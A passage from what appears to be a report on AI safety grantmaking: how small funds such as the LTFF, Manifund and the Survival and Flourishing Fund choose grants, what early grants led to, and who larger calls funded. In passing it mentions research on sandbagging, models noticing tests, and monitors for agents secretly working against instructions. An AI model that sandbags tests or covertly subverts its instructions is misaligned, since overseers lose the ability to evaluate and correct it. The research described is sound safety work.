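Most of the large calls suited people who already had the support of a university or nonprofit. A researcher who wanted to leave a job and try an idea for six months needed a smaller grant and a faster decision. Several funds made such grants, and a few recipients later started organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2023–24 was about $38,000, roughly a tenth of the average in Schmidt Sciences' first round.

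| Fund | Who chooses the grants | Money | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Part-time managers, by vote | Just under $35M since 2017 | Closing, with a successor open |
| Manifund regranting | 22 individuals, each acting alone | $5.1M since 2023 | Raising money for another year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, an algorithm and the donor | About $35M in 2025 | 2026 results due in the autumn |
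| FAR.AI grants | FAR.AI, from experts' nominations | $12M from Open Philanthropy | Four recipients named |
| AI Safety Fund | Its manager, now the Frontier Model Forum | Over $10M | Spending what remains |

### Part-time managers who vote

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) opened in 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. Most of its managers did research or ran organisations and made grants on the side, because the fund wanted grantmakers who did the kind of work it funded.

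The fund originally took applications in fixed rounds, but moved to rolling applications in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). After a first check, one manager investigated each serious proposal, sometimes with help from outside experts, and the managers could put it to a vote. If one manager was very keen and the others were neutral, the fund leaned towards funding it, because the managers believed that the biggest successes were more likely to come from grants that someone strongly favoured than from grants that merely drew no objections.

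Zhang, Parikh and colleagues gave an example in the fund's report on May 2023 to March 2024. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, asked for money for staff and software. The fund manager who investigated the proposal strongly favoured it. Two others studied it closely and thought it fell below the fund's standard, and some managers worried that the group was doing too much with about 15 projects. After a vote, the fund gave the group $99,330.

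In those 11 months the fund considered 825 applications. It rejected 153 without a full evaluation and accepted 159, or 19%. It paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. One of the smallest was $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent processors. Clymer had worked on communications and on recruiting people to AI safety. The project was Clymer's first technical work in the field, and it led to a published paper and a benchmark. Few universities would process a research contract for $1,500, so a fund that makes grants this small can test a newcomer's ability before anyone risks much.

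The fund's standard for accepting proposals depended on how much money it had. The managers raised the standard in late 2022, when money for the field fell, and again as their own cash ran short. The standard peaked around September 2023, and they later lowered it to roughly its early 2023 level. An applicant narrowly rejected that September might have succeeded with the same proposal six months later.

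In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they were stepping down and closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gave several reasons. Other funders now ran large programmes for small grants, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Another reason was that the fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as possible. Some of the grants the managers liked best went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, which created legal risks for CEA and took a lot of time. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, had started to rule out ideas because they would be awkward for CEA to handle.

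The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applicants and other long-term projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They did not pass on the old name, because they thought the fund's record belonged to the people who had made its decisions.

The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and plans to keep applications open permanently. EA Funds, the part of CEA that runs it, says grants will typically be under $150,000 and rarely over $300,000. Giving What We Can noted in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, the other fund it had relied on for advice in this area, was also closing.

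### Regrantors who decide alone

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a website for charitable funding, does not use the vote. It started its regranting programme in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, according to Manifund. It gives each "regrantor" a personal budget, which Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, put at $50,000 to $400,000. The regrantor finds a project and recommends a grant. Manifund then reviews the recommendation and sends the money, which can take less than a week, according to a draft of its 2025 announcement.

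Many of these grants would be awkward for a donor to make directly. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* gives travel costs, independent researchers and very young organisations as examples. A donor who gives through a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity, would first need an established nonprofit to receive the grant on the grantee's behalf.

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, but regrantors can combine their budgets or make a large grant on their own. Five of them together gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle superintelligent AI. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney.

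Much of the programme's $5.1 million went to projects other than alignment research. Regrantors paid $100,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and smaller sums towards a TikTok channel and an experiment on reducing the need for sleep.

In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund asked donors for $2 million to repeat the previous year's programme, or $5 million for a larger one with about 35 regrantors. It also invited AI company employees, who often had good judgement but until recently little spare money, to fund part of their own regranting budgets. This would bring in more money but probably not a wider range of people to decide how to spend it.

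### An algorithm that combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away much more than either of them, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund distributed $2 million in its late 2019 round and about $42 million in two rounds in 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a sister programme for people who needed a fast decision.

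An applicant first asks for a speculation grant. The fund has given some people budgets for these grants, which they can use to pay promising applicants before the main round ends. If the fund later awards the applicant more in the main round, it deducts the speculation grant from the total. If it awards less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant.

In the main round, a group of "recommenders" read the applications. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained, they don't give each applicant a single score. They estimate how much good the next dollar would do, which usually falls as an applicant gets more money. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns. If $v_{ij}(x)$ is the value that recommender $i$ puts on the next dollar for applicant $j$, who already has $x$ dollars, then on recommender $i$'s turn the next slice of money goes to the applicant with the highest

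$$v_{ij}(x_j)$$

Suppose two recommenders each have $200,000 to allocate in slices of $100,000, and value three applicants as follows. Neither sees any value in giving Beta a second slice or either of the other applicants a third slice.

| Slice of $100,000 | First recommender | Second recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first slice | 10 | 9 |
| Alpha, second slice | 4 | 3 |
| Beta, first slice | 6 | 0 |
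| Gamma, first slice | 3 | 7 |
| Gamma, second slice | 1 | 6 |

The first recommender gives $100,000 to Alpha. The second also likes Alpha, but Alpha already has its most useful $100,000, so the second chooses Gamma. The first then picks Beta, and the second gives Gamma another $100,000. Alpha and Beta end up with $100,000 each and Gamma with $200,000. If the fund had averaged the scores, Beta would have received nothing, because the second recommender saw no value in it. The process is meant to favour projects that at least one person is excited about, much like the way the LTFF votes.

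The donor similarly estimates how useful it would be to let each recommender direct more of the money. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers until the last meeting. The algorithm's output is advisory, and the donor can still change the final amounts.

The results depend heavily on who the recommenders are. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve, divided into a main group of six, a group of three that emphasised freedom and a group of three that emphasised fairness. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. The freedom group accounted for $1,561,000 of this and the main group for $46,000. If three other people had made up the freedom group, the institute might have received very little.

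The fund also added an artificial recommender that year, which averaged everyone's values. It directed about a tenth of the money and accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. This suggests that many of the twelve recommenders supported FAR.AI but few did so strongly.

Some of the 2025 money came as matching pledges, which an organisation could collect only by raising money from other donors. Recommendations in the round totalled $34.3 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had predicted. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds and to have results in the autumn. It does not appear to have published them yet.

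In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who had helped develop the software, opened a version of the process to other donors. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) described a rule for sharing costs. Suppose a donor with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor pays the last $50,000 alone. Without such a rule, each might wait for the other to pay, or both might fund the whole project.

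The people who evaluate applications receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. The payment may attract good evaluators who could not otherwise spare the time, but it also gives them a reason to impress donors, which can differ from choosing good projects. Habryka planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round and announce the recommendations by 22 October, but no results appear to be public.

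### A nonprofit and an industry group as grantmakers

FAR.AI's programme is simpler. Experts nominate researchers, and FAR.AI chooses which ones to fund with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. This way, Open Philanthropy could make one large decision instead of dozens of small ones, though FAR.AI also has too few reviewers.

*Grantmaking* names four recipients, all at universities. Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley, for example, is working on ways to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, using games such as chess and Go where such systems already exist. FAR.AI does not give the size of any grant, so it is unclear how much of the $12 million it has spent. It said it would soon invite public proposals, which would help researchers whom no expert had nominated.

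The AI Safety Fund gives larger grants. It chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and awarded them over $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Several of the projects were about biological weapons or cyberattacks. In one of the projects closer to alignment, Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs that an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. The monitors do this without access to the model's internal workings.

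The companies and philanthropies behind the fund originally put the Meridian Institute in charge, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described it as the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing and the Frontier Model Forum took over, so an association of AI companies now manages a fund that pays outsiders to test AI companies' models. The Forum called the selection process rigorous but did not say who the reviewers were or how it handled conflicts of interest.

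The change of manager may also have slowed the fund. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the forum announced the winners on 11 December. The winners had been paid by then and may have known for months that they had won, but people outside the fund could not see what it was doing. The forum intends to spend the rest of the money on narrowly defined projects, so a new organisation is unlikely to get funding from it.

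### What became of the first grants

**Timaeus** is the clearest case of an organisation that began with a small grant. Its founders wanted to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that helps explain how a model's structure changes during training, to alignment. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, gave them $143,000. Richardson noted that these regrantors were Timaeus's first funders but not its largest. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process recommended $426,000 and Lightspeed Grants another $29,400. (The figure of $500,000 in Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* seems to be a rough one.)

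In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $276,000 for Timaeus, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge. In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving left the institute to start. In June, when the nonprofit was still called Sequent, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that its founders had started it because they believed "alignment is not on track". One of them, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured university post to work on the theory.

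Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, about 1,100 times Timaeus's first grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* gives a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. Timaeus no longer exists as a separate organisation, but its founders' research has far more money than before.

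Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treated the first grant as an investment. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

$$\frac{0.2 \times \$160\text{ million}}{\$599{,}700} \approx 53$$

By this estimate, the regrantors' $143,000 had grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost. But this conclusion depends on uncertain assumptions. If we count only the guaranteed $108 million, the stake would be worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the programme's cost. The 20% is also a guess, as Manifund more or less admits.

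A bigger problem is that the calculation counts a later donor's spending as a return. Investors can sell their shares when a company's value rises, but a charity that receives $160 million still has to produce something with the money, and could spend it badly. The grant is good evidence that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of the team, but much weaker evidence that the team has made AI safer.

**Apollo Research**, which tests whether AI models deceive or scheme against their users, is a weaker example. It launched in May 2023 with eight people and had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Manifund's regrantors added $335,000 between August and December. Manifund acknowledged that its contribution was less exciting because others had funded Apollo first. Apollo now has around forty staff and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before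 release. Manifund guessed that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, after becoming a company that can pursue both profit and a public purpose.

Apollo's early funders also took the risk, but with a large sum. A team of eight could not have lasted long on the LTFF's average grant. Small grants work best when one or two people can show something useful before they need colleagues.

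**Neuronpedia** started with an even smaller grant. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave it $2,500 in July 2023, its first funding, when the plan was to make a game. Neuronpedia later dropped the game and built free software for examining the inner workings of AI models, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic have used it. A project grant with fixed milestones might have required it to finish the game. It has also received money from the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. OpenAI's 2024 tax return does not list Neuronpedia under its own name among the Superalignment payments, so it may be one of the recipients missing from that list.

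The same two regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of independent research. Bloom released a widely used software library for studying models, worked with Neuronpedia, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. The grant helped produce a research leader, which is a success by the field's standards, but it would not appear in a count of surviving organisations because it produced no lasting independent group.

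Some of the best results were outside alignment. In October 2023 Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 so that, instead of looking for a job, he could spend five weeks studying whether AI systems might be conscious. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and examined the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Manifund chose these stories because they went well. It asked Claude to rank its past grants and wrote about six of the top eight. Its review does not report how many of the 201 projects still exist, though someone could check using its public list of every grant. EA Funds expects most of its successor fund's grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to make up for the rest. If that is right, the successes are weak evidence of how a typical grant turns out, and a fair assessment needs to include the failures.

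### Fast decisions among friends

The speed of these funds matters most to people with no salary. As EA Funds put it, "People need to eat and keep the lights on." An applicant who waits six months for an answer may give up on the project and take a safe job or start a PhD.

But small funds are not always fast. The LTFF once took so long over a request for a year's stipend that the applicant found most of the money elsewhere, and the fund paid only the difference. EA Funds has declined to promise response times for the new fund until it is sure it can meet them, and has warned that early applicants will wait longer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had an April application deadline, with results due in the autumn. Applicants can get money sooner through its speculation grants, but those who don't get one are also less likely to be considered in the main round.

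Payment can add a delay after a decision. Lightcone Commons gives donors two months to pay after committing, and Habryka has said he will permanently exclude any who don't. Excluding a donor protects future applicants more than the applicant still waiting for the money, though Habryka also promised to look for a replacement donor.

Manifund defends part-time grantmakers by arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Its reasoning is that everyone knows a few excellent opportunities that others have missed, and a professional with a large budget runs out of them. The argument is persuasive for small budgets, but it would be weaker if Manifund gave the same 22 people ten times as much, since they would run out too.

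Knowing the applicant personally can also reveal problems that a proposal doesn't show. The LTFF's managers sometimes turned down projects that looked good because they had private information about them. Those projects could then go to another funder who knew less. A regrantor acting alone is more exposed to this risk than a committee, and at least one, Neel Nanda, has worried about it. Explaining a $60,000 grant for a blogging fellowship, he wrote that the project had gone unfunded because of a gap in the funding system, and that no other funder had rejected it for a good reason.

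The same few people appear repeatedly, however. In 2021 Habryka, Hubinger and Adam Gleave were all LTFF managers. Hubinger later backed Timaeus and Apollo as a Manifund regrantor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which receives and distributes grants. Apollo benefited from regrants in 2023, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo was on Manifund's list of regrantors for 2025. Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, received $135,000 from regrantors in the 2025 programme, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for it that year.

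There is no sign that any of these people acted improperly, and a funder who knows nobody in alignment would probably choose badly. But a capable person in Lagos or São Paulo with no contacts in the field is unlikely to meet a regrantor by chance. Manifund has said that it deliberately gave some budgets to less connected people, and some of them did well.

The funds have handled conflicts of interest mainly by disclosing them. Lauren Mangla, for instance, gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000 through Manifund and publicly disclosed that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. When the LTFF decided to send much of its remaining money through Habryka's platform, Lightcone waived its fees, about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. A reader welcomed this but replied that "conflict of interest is about more than admin fees", since the evaluators would inevitably be judging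 friends and former colleagues. The reader was right that the waiver left larger conflicts in place.

A light review is reasonable for a $2,500 grant, because a panel of experts could easily cost more than the grant. But a small grant can influence much larger ones. Manifund considers this a strength and says its early support for Timaeus sent a strong signal to other funders. However, if later funders rely on that signal and know the first funder socially, one person's quick judgement may influence millions of dollars in grants that nobody has reviewed independently.

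Publishing the reasons for each grant is an easy way to guard against this. Manifund does so for many of its grants, which lets later funders see how much the first one knew. The LTFF was less open. In its 2023–24 report, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 asked the fund to publish nothing about them. Together they received $1.3 million, about a quarter of what the fund paid out. Some had good reasons, such as sensitive research on biological weapons. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, suspected that others found it inconvenient to have their funding made public.

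## Who was funded, according to the award lists

Manifund's regrantors often explained publicly whom they funded and why. For the larger calls, the best evidence of who was funded comes from award lists, university announcements and acknowledgements in papers. These sources identify the leaders of 6 of the 27 projects in Schmidt Sciences' first round and 12 of the Alignment Project's 60. At least half of those identified had tenure, and most of the early-career researchers were already working on AI safety.

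### The lists and how to count

The most detailed list of names, which predates these calls, is Open Philanthropy's list of 23 recipients of its 2021–22 alignment competition, with their institutions and research topics. Open Philanthropy introduced it with "Recipients include", so even this list is incomplete. A later version, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, has at least one more name, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, and a total about $900,000 higher. (Good Ventures is the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.) The list is still useful for checking whether someone funded since 2023 had received alignment money before.

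Schmidt Sciences lists all 27 projects from its first round by title only. It named three of the project leaders in its announcement: Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The University of Illinois identified two more, Daniel Kang and Bo Li. A sixth leader is probably Huan Sun of Ohio State, because one title matches the subject of the Schmidt grant she received in 2025.

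The UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the Alignment Project awards links to a full list of awardees. The counts here cover 12 projects that the institute, the grantees or their employers have described in more detail. The 12 include the four Canadian projects that CIFAR paid for, on the assumption that these are among the 60.

The table takes career stages from the announcements, which don't give everyone's rank. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli count as tenured because both are long-standing members of Stanford's faculty. "Yes" in the last column means the leaders already had alignment funding or worked mainly on AI safety. This test is rough because someone can publish a paper on alignment without meeting either condition, so "Unclear" covers people whose usual subject is close enough to alignment that they may well have published on it.

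| Leaders | Institution | Career stage | Field | Earlier alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT | Tenured | Economics | None apparent |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse, Northwestern | Assistant professor; tenured | Economics | None apparent |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Rank not given | Physics | None apparent |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Tenured | Physics | Ganguli only |
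| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | Tenured | Reinforcement learning | Unclear |
| John Duchi | Stanford | Tenured | Statistics | Unclear |
| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Rank not given | Statistics | Unclear |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | Rank not given | Statistics | Unclear |
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Rank not given | Computer science | Unclear |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Junior group leaders | Computer science | Yes |
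| LawZero | Montreal | Nonprofit | Computer science | Yes |
| Arcadia Impact | London | Nonprofit | Computer science | Yes |

Of the 15 people in the table, seven have tenure, three lead junior research groups and one is an assistant professor. The announcements leave out the rank of the other four. None of the 15 is known to be a doctoral student, a postdoc or an independent researcher. Among the six Schmidt leaders, Bengio, Kolter, Narayanan and Sun have tenure, while Adams described Kang and Li only as professors.

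These numbers are not a reliable guide to the full programmes. The UK institute chose three of its examples to show the range of its awards, and universities with busy press offices are more likely to announce grants. CIFAR described all four of its projects, so Canada is probably overrepresented too.

### Young groups that had already chosen AI safety

The grant to a team in Tübingen, Germany, is the clearest example of funding for people early in their careers. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping won two years of funding, enough to pay five researchers full time. They will study test awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, and plan to publish ways to measure and reduce it.

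The grant came when two of the three had research groups to build. Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS institute in September 2025, the month the Alignment Project closed to applications, and Abdelnabi joined in October. The grant lets them hire without first spending a year on other applications. The ELLIS institute announced the award on 10 February, ten days before the UK institute published its own announcement.

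But none of the three was new to the field. Andriushchenko had set up a group called AI Safety and Alignment, Abdelnabi's group worked on safe AI agents, and Geiping already led a large team that studied safety and efficiency. The grant paid for more research by people who had already chosen the field. That may still help with the shortage of supervisors, since a young group leader who knows the field can start training staff sooner than an outsider who has to learn it first.

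Smolin is the only person in the table known to be both junior and from a distant field. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes Smolin as an assistant professor and Dworczak, the project's other leader, as an associate professor at Northwestern. The project is about misalignment, robustness and trust in people's dealings with AI. An assistant professor takes a larger risk than a senior colleague in working on this topic, because the economists who decide on tenure may not value papers about AI safety. A more senior partner probably reduces that risk.

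Only a handful of examples show that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants also went to junior faculty. WashU, for instance, announced a $133,000 grant to Chien-Ju Ho, then an assistant professor. Such grants are probably easier to find than grants to well-known professors, because $133,000 is much bigger news for an assistant professor than for the head of a large lab. The share of OpenAI's money that went to junior faculty therefore can't be estimated from the announced grants.

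### Established scholars from other fields

The UK AI Security Institute wanted researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", and eight of the 12 projects have leaders from outside mainstream computer science: three in statistics, two in economics, two in physics and one in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. All six known Schmidt leaders are computer scientists. Most of the people on Open Philanthropy's 2022 list were also computer scientists, though it included a few statisticians and engineers, and Ganguli.

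For some of the outsiders, alignment looks like a new application of work they were already doing. In *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, Van Roy, who works on reinforcement learning, will try to describe in general terms how training can produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. Duchi leads a second project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data AI agents would need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

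Jiang's project also builds on existing expertise. Statisticians have long studied events too rare to show up in ordinary samples, but AI researchers have made little use of their methods, as Amii pointed out. Jiang will apply those methods to failures of language models. Open Philanthropy had starred nearly the same problem in its 2025 call, so Jiang, an outsider, had skills for work that alignment researchers already wanted done. Kong, the other Alberta statistician, will study whether developers can rely on further training to correct a model that starts to misbehave after release, or whether they need stronger safeguards.

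Kahn's project is harder to classify as alignment research. Brooks reported that Kahn will use simulated data from high-energy physics to study how models learn. Researchers know exactly which quantities produced the simulated data, so they can check whether a model has found them or has only learned to make good predictions, which nobody can do with text from the web. The research could eventually help people tell what a model has learned, which matters for alignment. For now it is basic science about machine learning, and a funder could reasonably have left it to a physics or computer science programme.

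Judging by their titles, at least four of the Schmidt projects use methods from outside computer science: meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies; conformal prediction, a statistical way to attach guarantees to a model's answers; measurement theory; and dynamic games. A computer scientist could use any of these, so the titles aren't proof that the round attracted people from other departments. Only 2 of the 27 titles contain the word "alignment", as do 2 of the 20 in the later round on reasoning models.

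### Is a senior economist a new alignment leader?

The grants to Bergemann and Morris are the best test of whether funding can turn an eminent outsider into an alignment researcher. Both hold named chairs and made their reputations in mechanism design, the study of rules and incentives.

Less than seven months after the award, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, asked how to supervise an AI system when nobody knows its goals or abilities. One of their examples is sandbagging, in which a capable model deliberately does badly on a test. A model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks, so the paper builds on earlier economic research about people who can withhold evidence but can't invent it. It also draws on Bergemann and Morris's 2005 theory of rules that work even when the designer knows little about what the participants believe.

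These economic theorists are new alignment leaders by the simplest definition, since they had apparently done no alignment research before and now direct some. But the field is mainly short of people who can supervise others, and economic theorists usually work with one or two co-authors and advise doctoral students one at a time. They may therefore bring fewer researchers into alignment than a computer scientist who switches fields along with a whole laboratory.

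An Alignment Project grant lasts long enough to write a good paper, but both economists had spent more than two decades on mechanism design and could easily go back to it. Tenure makes it easier for them to enter a new field and to leave it. They also need the money less than a new assistant professor does. A theorist at Yale or MIT already has a salary and an office, and can work on alignment whenever it seems interesting enough. The call may have mattered mostly because it brought the problem to their attention.

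Their influence on other economists could prove more valuable than their own research. A doctoral student will find it easier to persuade a committee to accept a thesis on AI alignment if Stephen Morris has published on the subject. With Smolin and Dworczak, at least four economists now lead projects on related questions, which is enough to fill a conference session and referee each other's papers.

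The paper's other author, Andrew Koh, may also matter more in the long run. Koh works at Columbia and Google DeepMind, a closer connection to AI companies than the paper lists for the other two. The UK institute's announcement named only Bergemann and Morris, along with unnamed "colleagues". Economists list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did most of the work. If Koh goes on to run an alignment group, the grant will have helped to produce a research leader whom the announcement didn't name.

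It is therefore too early to put Bergemann and Morris in the same category as the leaders of the Tübingen groups. They are unusually able new contributors, but whether they become leaders of the field depends on whether they supervise other people's alignment research and what they work on after the grant ends.

### Countries and universities

The Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries and funded projects in 8, so at least 34 countries had applicants but no funded project. Of the 12 projects in the table, five are in Canada, four are in the United States, one is in Germany, one is in the UK, and one is shared between France and the United States. All 12 are in North America or Western Europe, but three of the eight funded countries are missing from the table.

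Several things could explain this. Applicants from most of the 42 countries may have sent only one or two proposals each, in which case a success rate of 7.5% would leave many countries with nothing. For example, a country with three applications would have had about a 79% chance of winning no grants if every proposal had the same odds:

$$(1 - 0.075)^3 \approx 0.79$$

The partners' separate scoring criteria may also have favoured applicants from particular countries. The number of applications from each country would help distinguish bad luck from a preference for familiar places.

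Earlier lists were at least as geographically narrow. Of the 23 people on Open Philanthropy's list, 20 worked in the United States, two in Canada and one in the UK. Five of the six known leaders in Schmidt Sciences' first round work in the United States, and the sixth, Bengio, is in Canada.

A few universities also appear repeatedly. Stanford hosts three of the 12 Alignment Project teams, so at least 5% of the 60 awards went to one of the 466 institutions that applied. It also employed three of the people on Open Philanthropy's 2022 list and received $524,000 from OpenAI in 2024. Good researchers tend to gather at rich universities, so some concentration would occur even in a fair competition. But a Stanford professor can usually find other funding and has colleagues who know the field, so the same grant might make more difference at a university with neither.

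### People who received money more than once

Adding up the awards from different programmes overcounts new leaders, because some people won several. Ganguli received money for interpretability from Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 competition, then won an Alignment Project grant with Silverstein. Kang was funded in the same Open Philanthropy competition, for work on improving human feedback, and later in Schmidt Sciences' first round. Bengio won a Schmidt grant before LawZero won money from the Alignment Project. Sun received a Schmidt grant and two from Open Philanthropy within a year.

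Organisations can also receive grants from more than one funder. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) had funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Most of the team work at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit.

Three of the six known Schmidt leaders have also received money from another alignment funder, directly or through their own organisation, as have people in at least three of the 12 Alignment Project teams. The true rates could be lower, because researchers with several grants are easier to find, or higher, because nobody has published a full list of names for OpenAI's grants or Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

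OpenAI's tax return lists 13 institutions that received Superalignment grants in 2024, and seven of them already had somebody on Open Philanthropy's 2022 list. This is weak evidence that OpenAI funded the same people at a university as large as Berkeley or Stanford, where it could easily have chosen others. The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago has a small faculty, so it is more likely that OpenAI funded David McAllester, who was on the 2022 list, or a close colleague, though this is only a guess.

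If Open Philanthropy's 2022 money drew Kang and Ganguli into alignment, their later awards suggest that they stayed interested in safety, as a funder would hope. But the credit for recruiting them then belongs to the earlier competition, and they would be counted twice if a later programme also counted them as new. Kang's change of topic complicates matters further, because measuring an agent's skill at cyberattacks is safety research but not alignment research.

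The Alignment Project sought applicants widely, but two of the seven members of its advisory board, Kolter and Bengio, had received grants from Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's backers.

Of the 12 Alignment Project teams in the table, three seem to consist entirely of people with no earlier alignment work, four include somebody who already had some, and five are unclear. If none of the five unclear teams or the other 48 projects had only new leaders, the total would be three of 60, and if all of them did, it would be 56. The real number is surely between these extremes, but the public descriptions of the winners don't give enough detail to narrow it much.

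### Rejected applicants and junior staff

Even a complete award list would not show whether a call favoured senior researchers, because it leaves out unsuccessful applicants. If junior researchers led 15 of the Alignment Project's 60 winning teams and submitted 200 of the 800 applications, their success rate would be 7.5%, the same as everyone else's. If they submitted 400 applications and still led 15 winning teams, their success rate would be under 4%, compared with more than 11% for senior researchers. The first result would suggest that the call needed to attract more junior applicants, and the second that reviewers preferred senior ones.

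Award lists also omit many of the people who do the research. The Tübingen grant has three leaders and pays for five researchers, whom the announcement does not name. The UK institute named only Silverstein and Ganguli as leaders of their project, not G. Bruno De Luca, who helped develop its method. The Arcadia Impact paper has six authors, including three equal first authors, but a list of grants by organisation would show only one nonprofit.

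These omissions matter because a professor who leads a project may have worked on alignment for years, while the postdoc who runs the experiments is new to it. A two-year grant gives that postdoc time to publish and apply for faculty jobs. Some of the new research leaders that funders hoped to find may therefore be employed on projects officially led by established alignment researchers.

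## Whether the funded groups lasted

Most of the recent grants are too new to show whether the groups they funded will last, which can only be judged once a group's first grant runs out. Many projects from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call will run into 2027, as may some of Schmidt Sciences' projects on reasoning models, and any two-year projects in the Alignment Project will not finish until 2028. If a group is still working on one of these grants in December 2026, that does not show it can continue after the grant ends.

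Enough time has passed since Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 competition to see what the recipients did after their grants ended. Open Philanthropy dates the awards to April 2022 and offered up to two years of funding, so most of the original grants should have ended by spring 2024, more than two and a half years ago.

### What counts as lasting

Whether a group lasted involves three separate questions: whether it still exists, whether it still works on alignment, and whether the same person leads it. A professor can drop alignment and keep a thriving lab, and a leader can take another job while students and colleagues carry on.

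It is fairly easy to check whether a nonprofit still exists, because it usually has to file accounts. This is harder to check for a university lab. Samuel Bowman, one of the 2022 recipients, announced a new lab on an NYU website and admitted that such labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". A lab like this may never formally close, and its web page can stay up long after the last student has left. New papers, students and grants are better evidence that a lab is still active. But they don't show much about how a grant affected a tenured professor, who would probably have had a lab anyway.

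Whether a group still works on alignment is a matter of judgement, because the subject has no clear boundary. Searching paper titles for "alignment" doesn't help much. David Bau, another recipient, has a 1994 paper called "Solving Alignment Using Elementary Linear Algebra", which is about compilers.

It can be hard to establish even where a group's leader works, because professors can take leave for years without resigning, or hold a university post and a company job at once. Two of the best-known recipients did one or the other.

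### The 2021–22 competition

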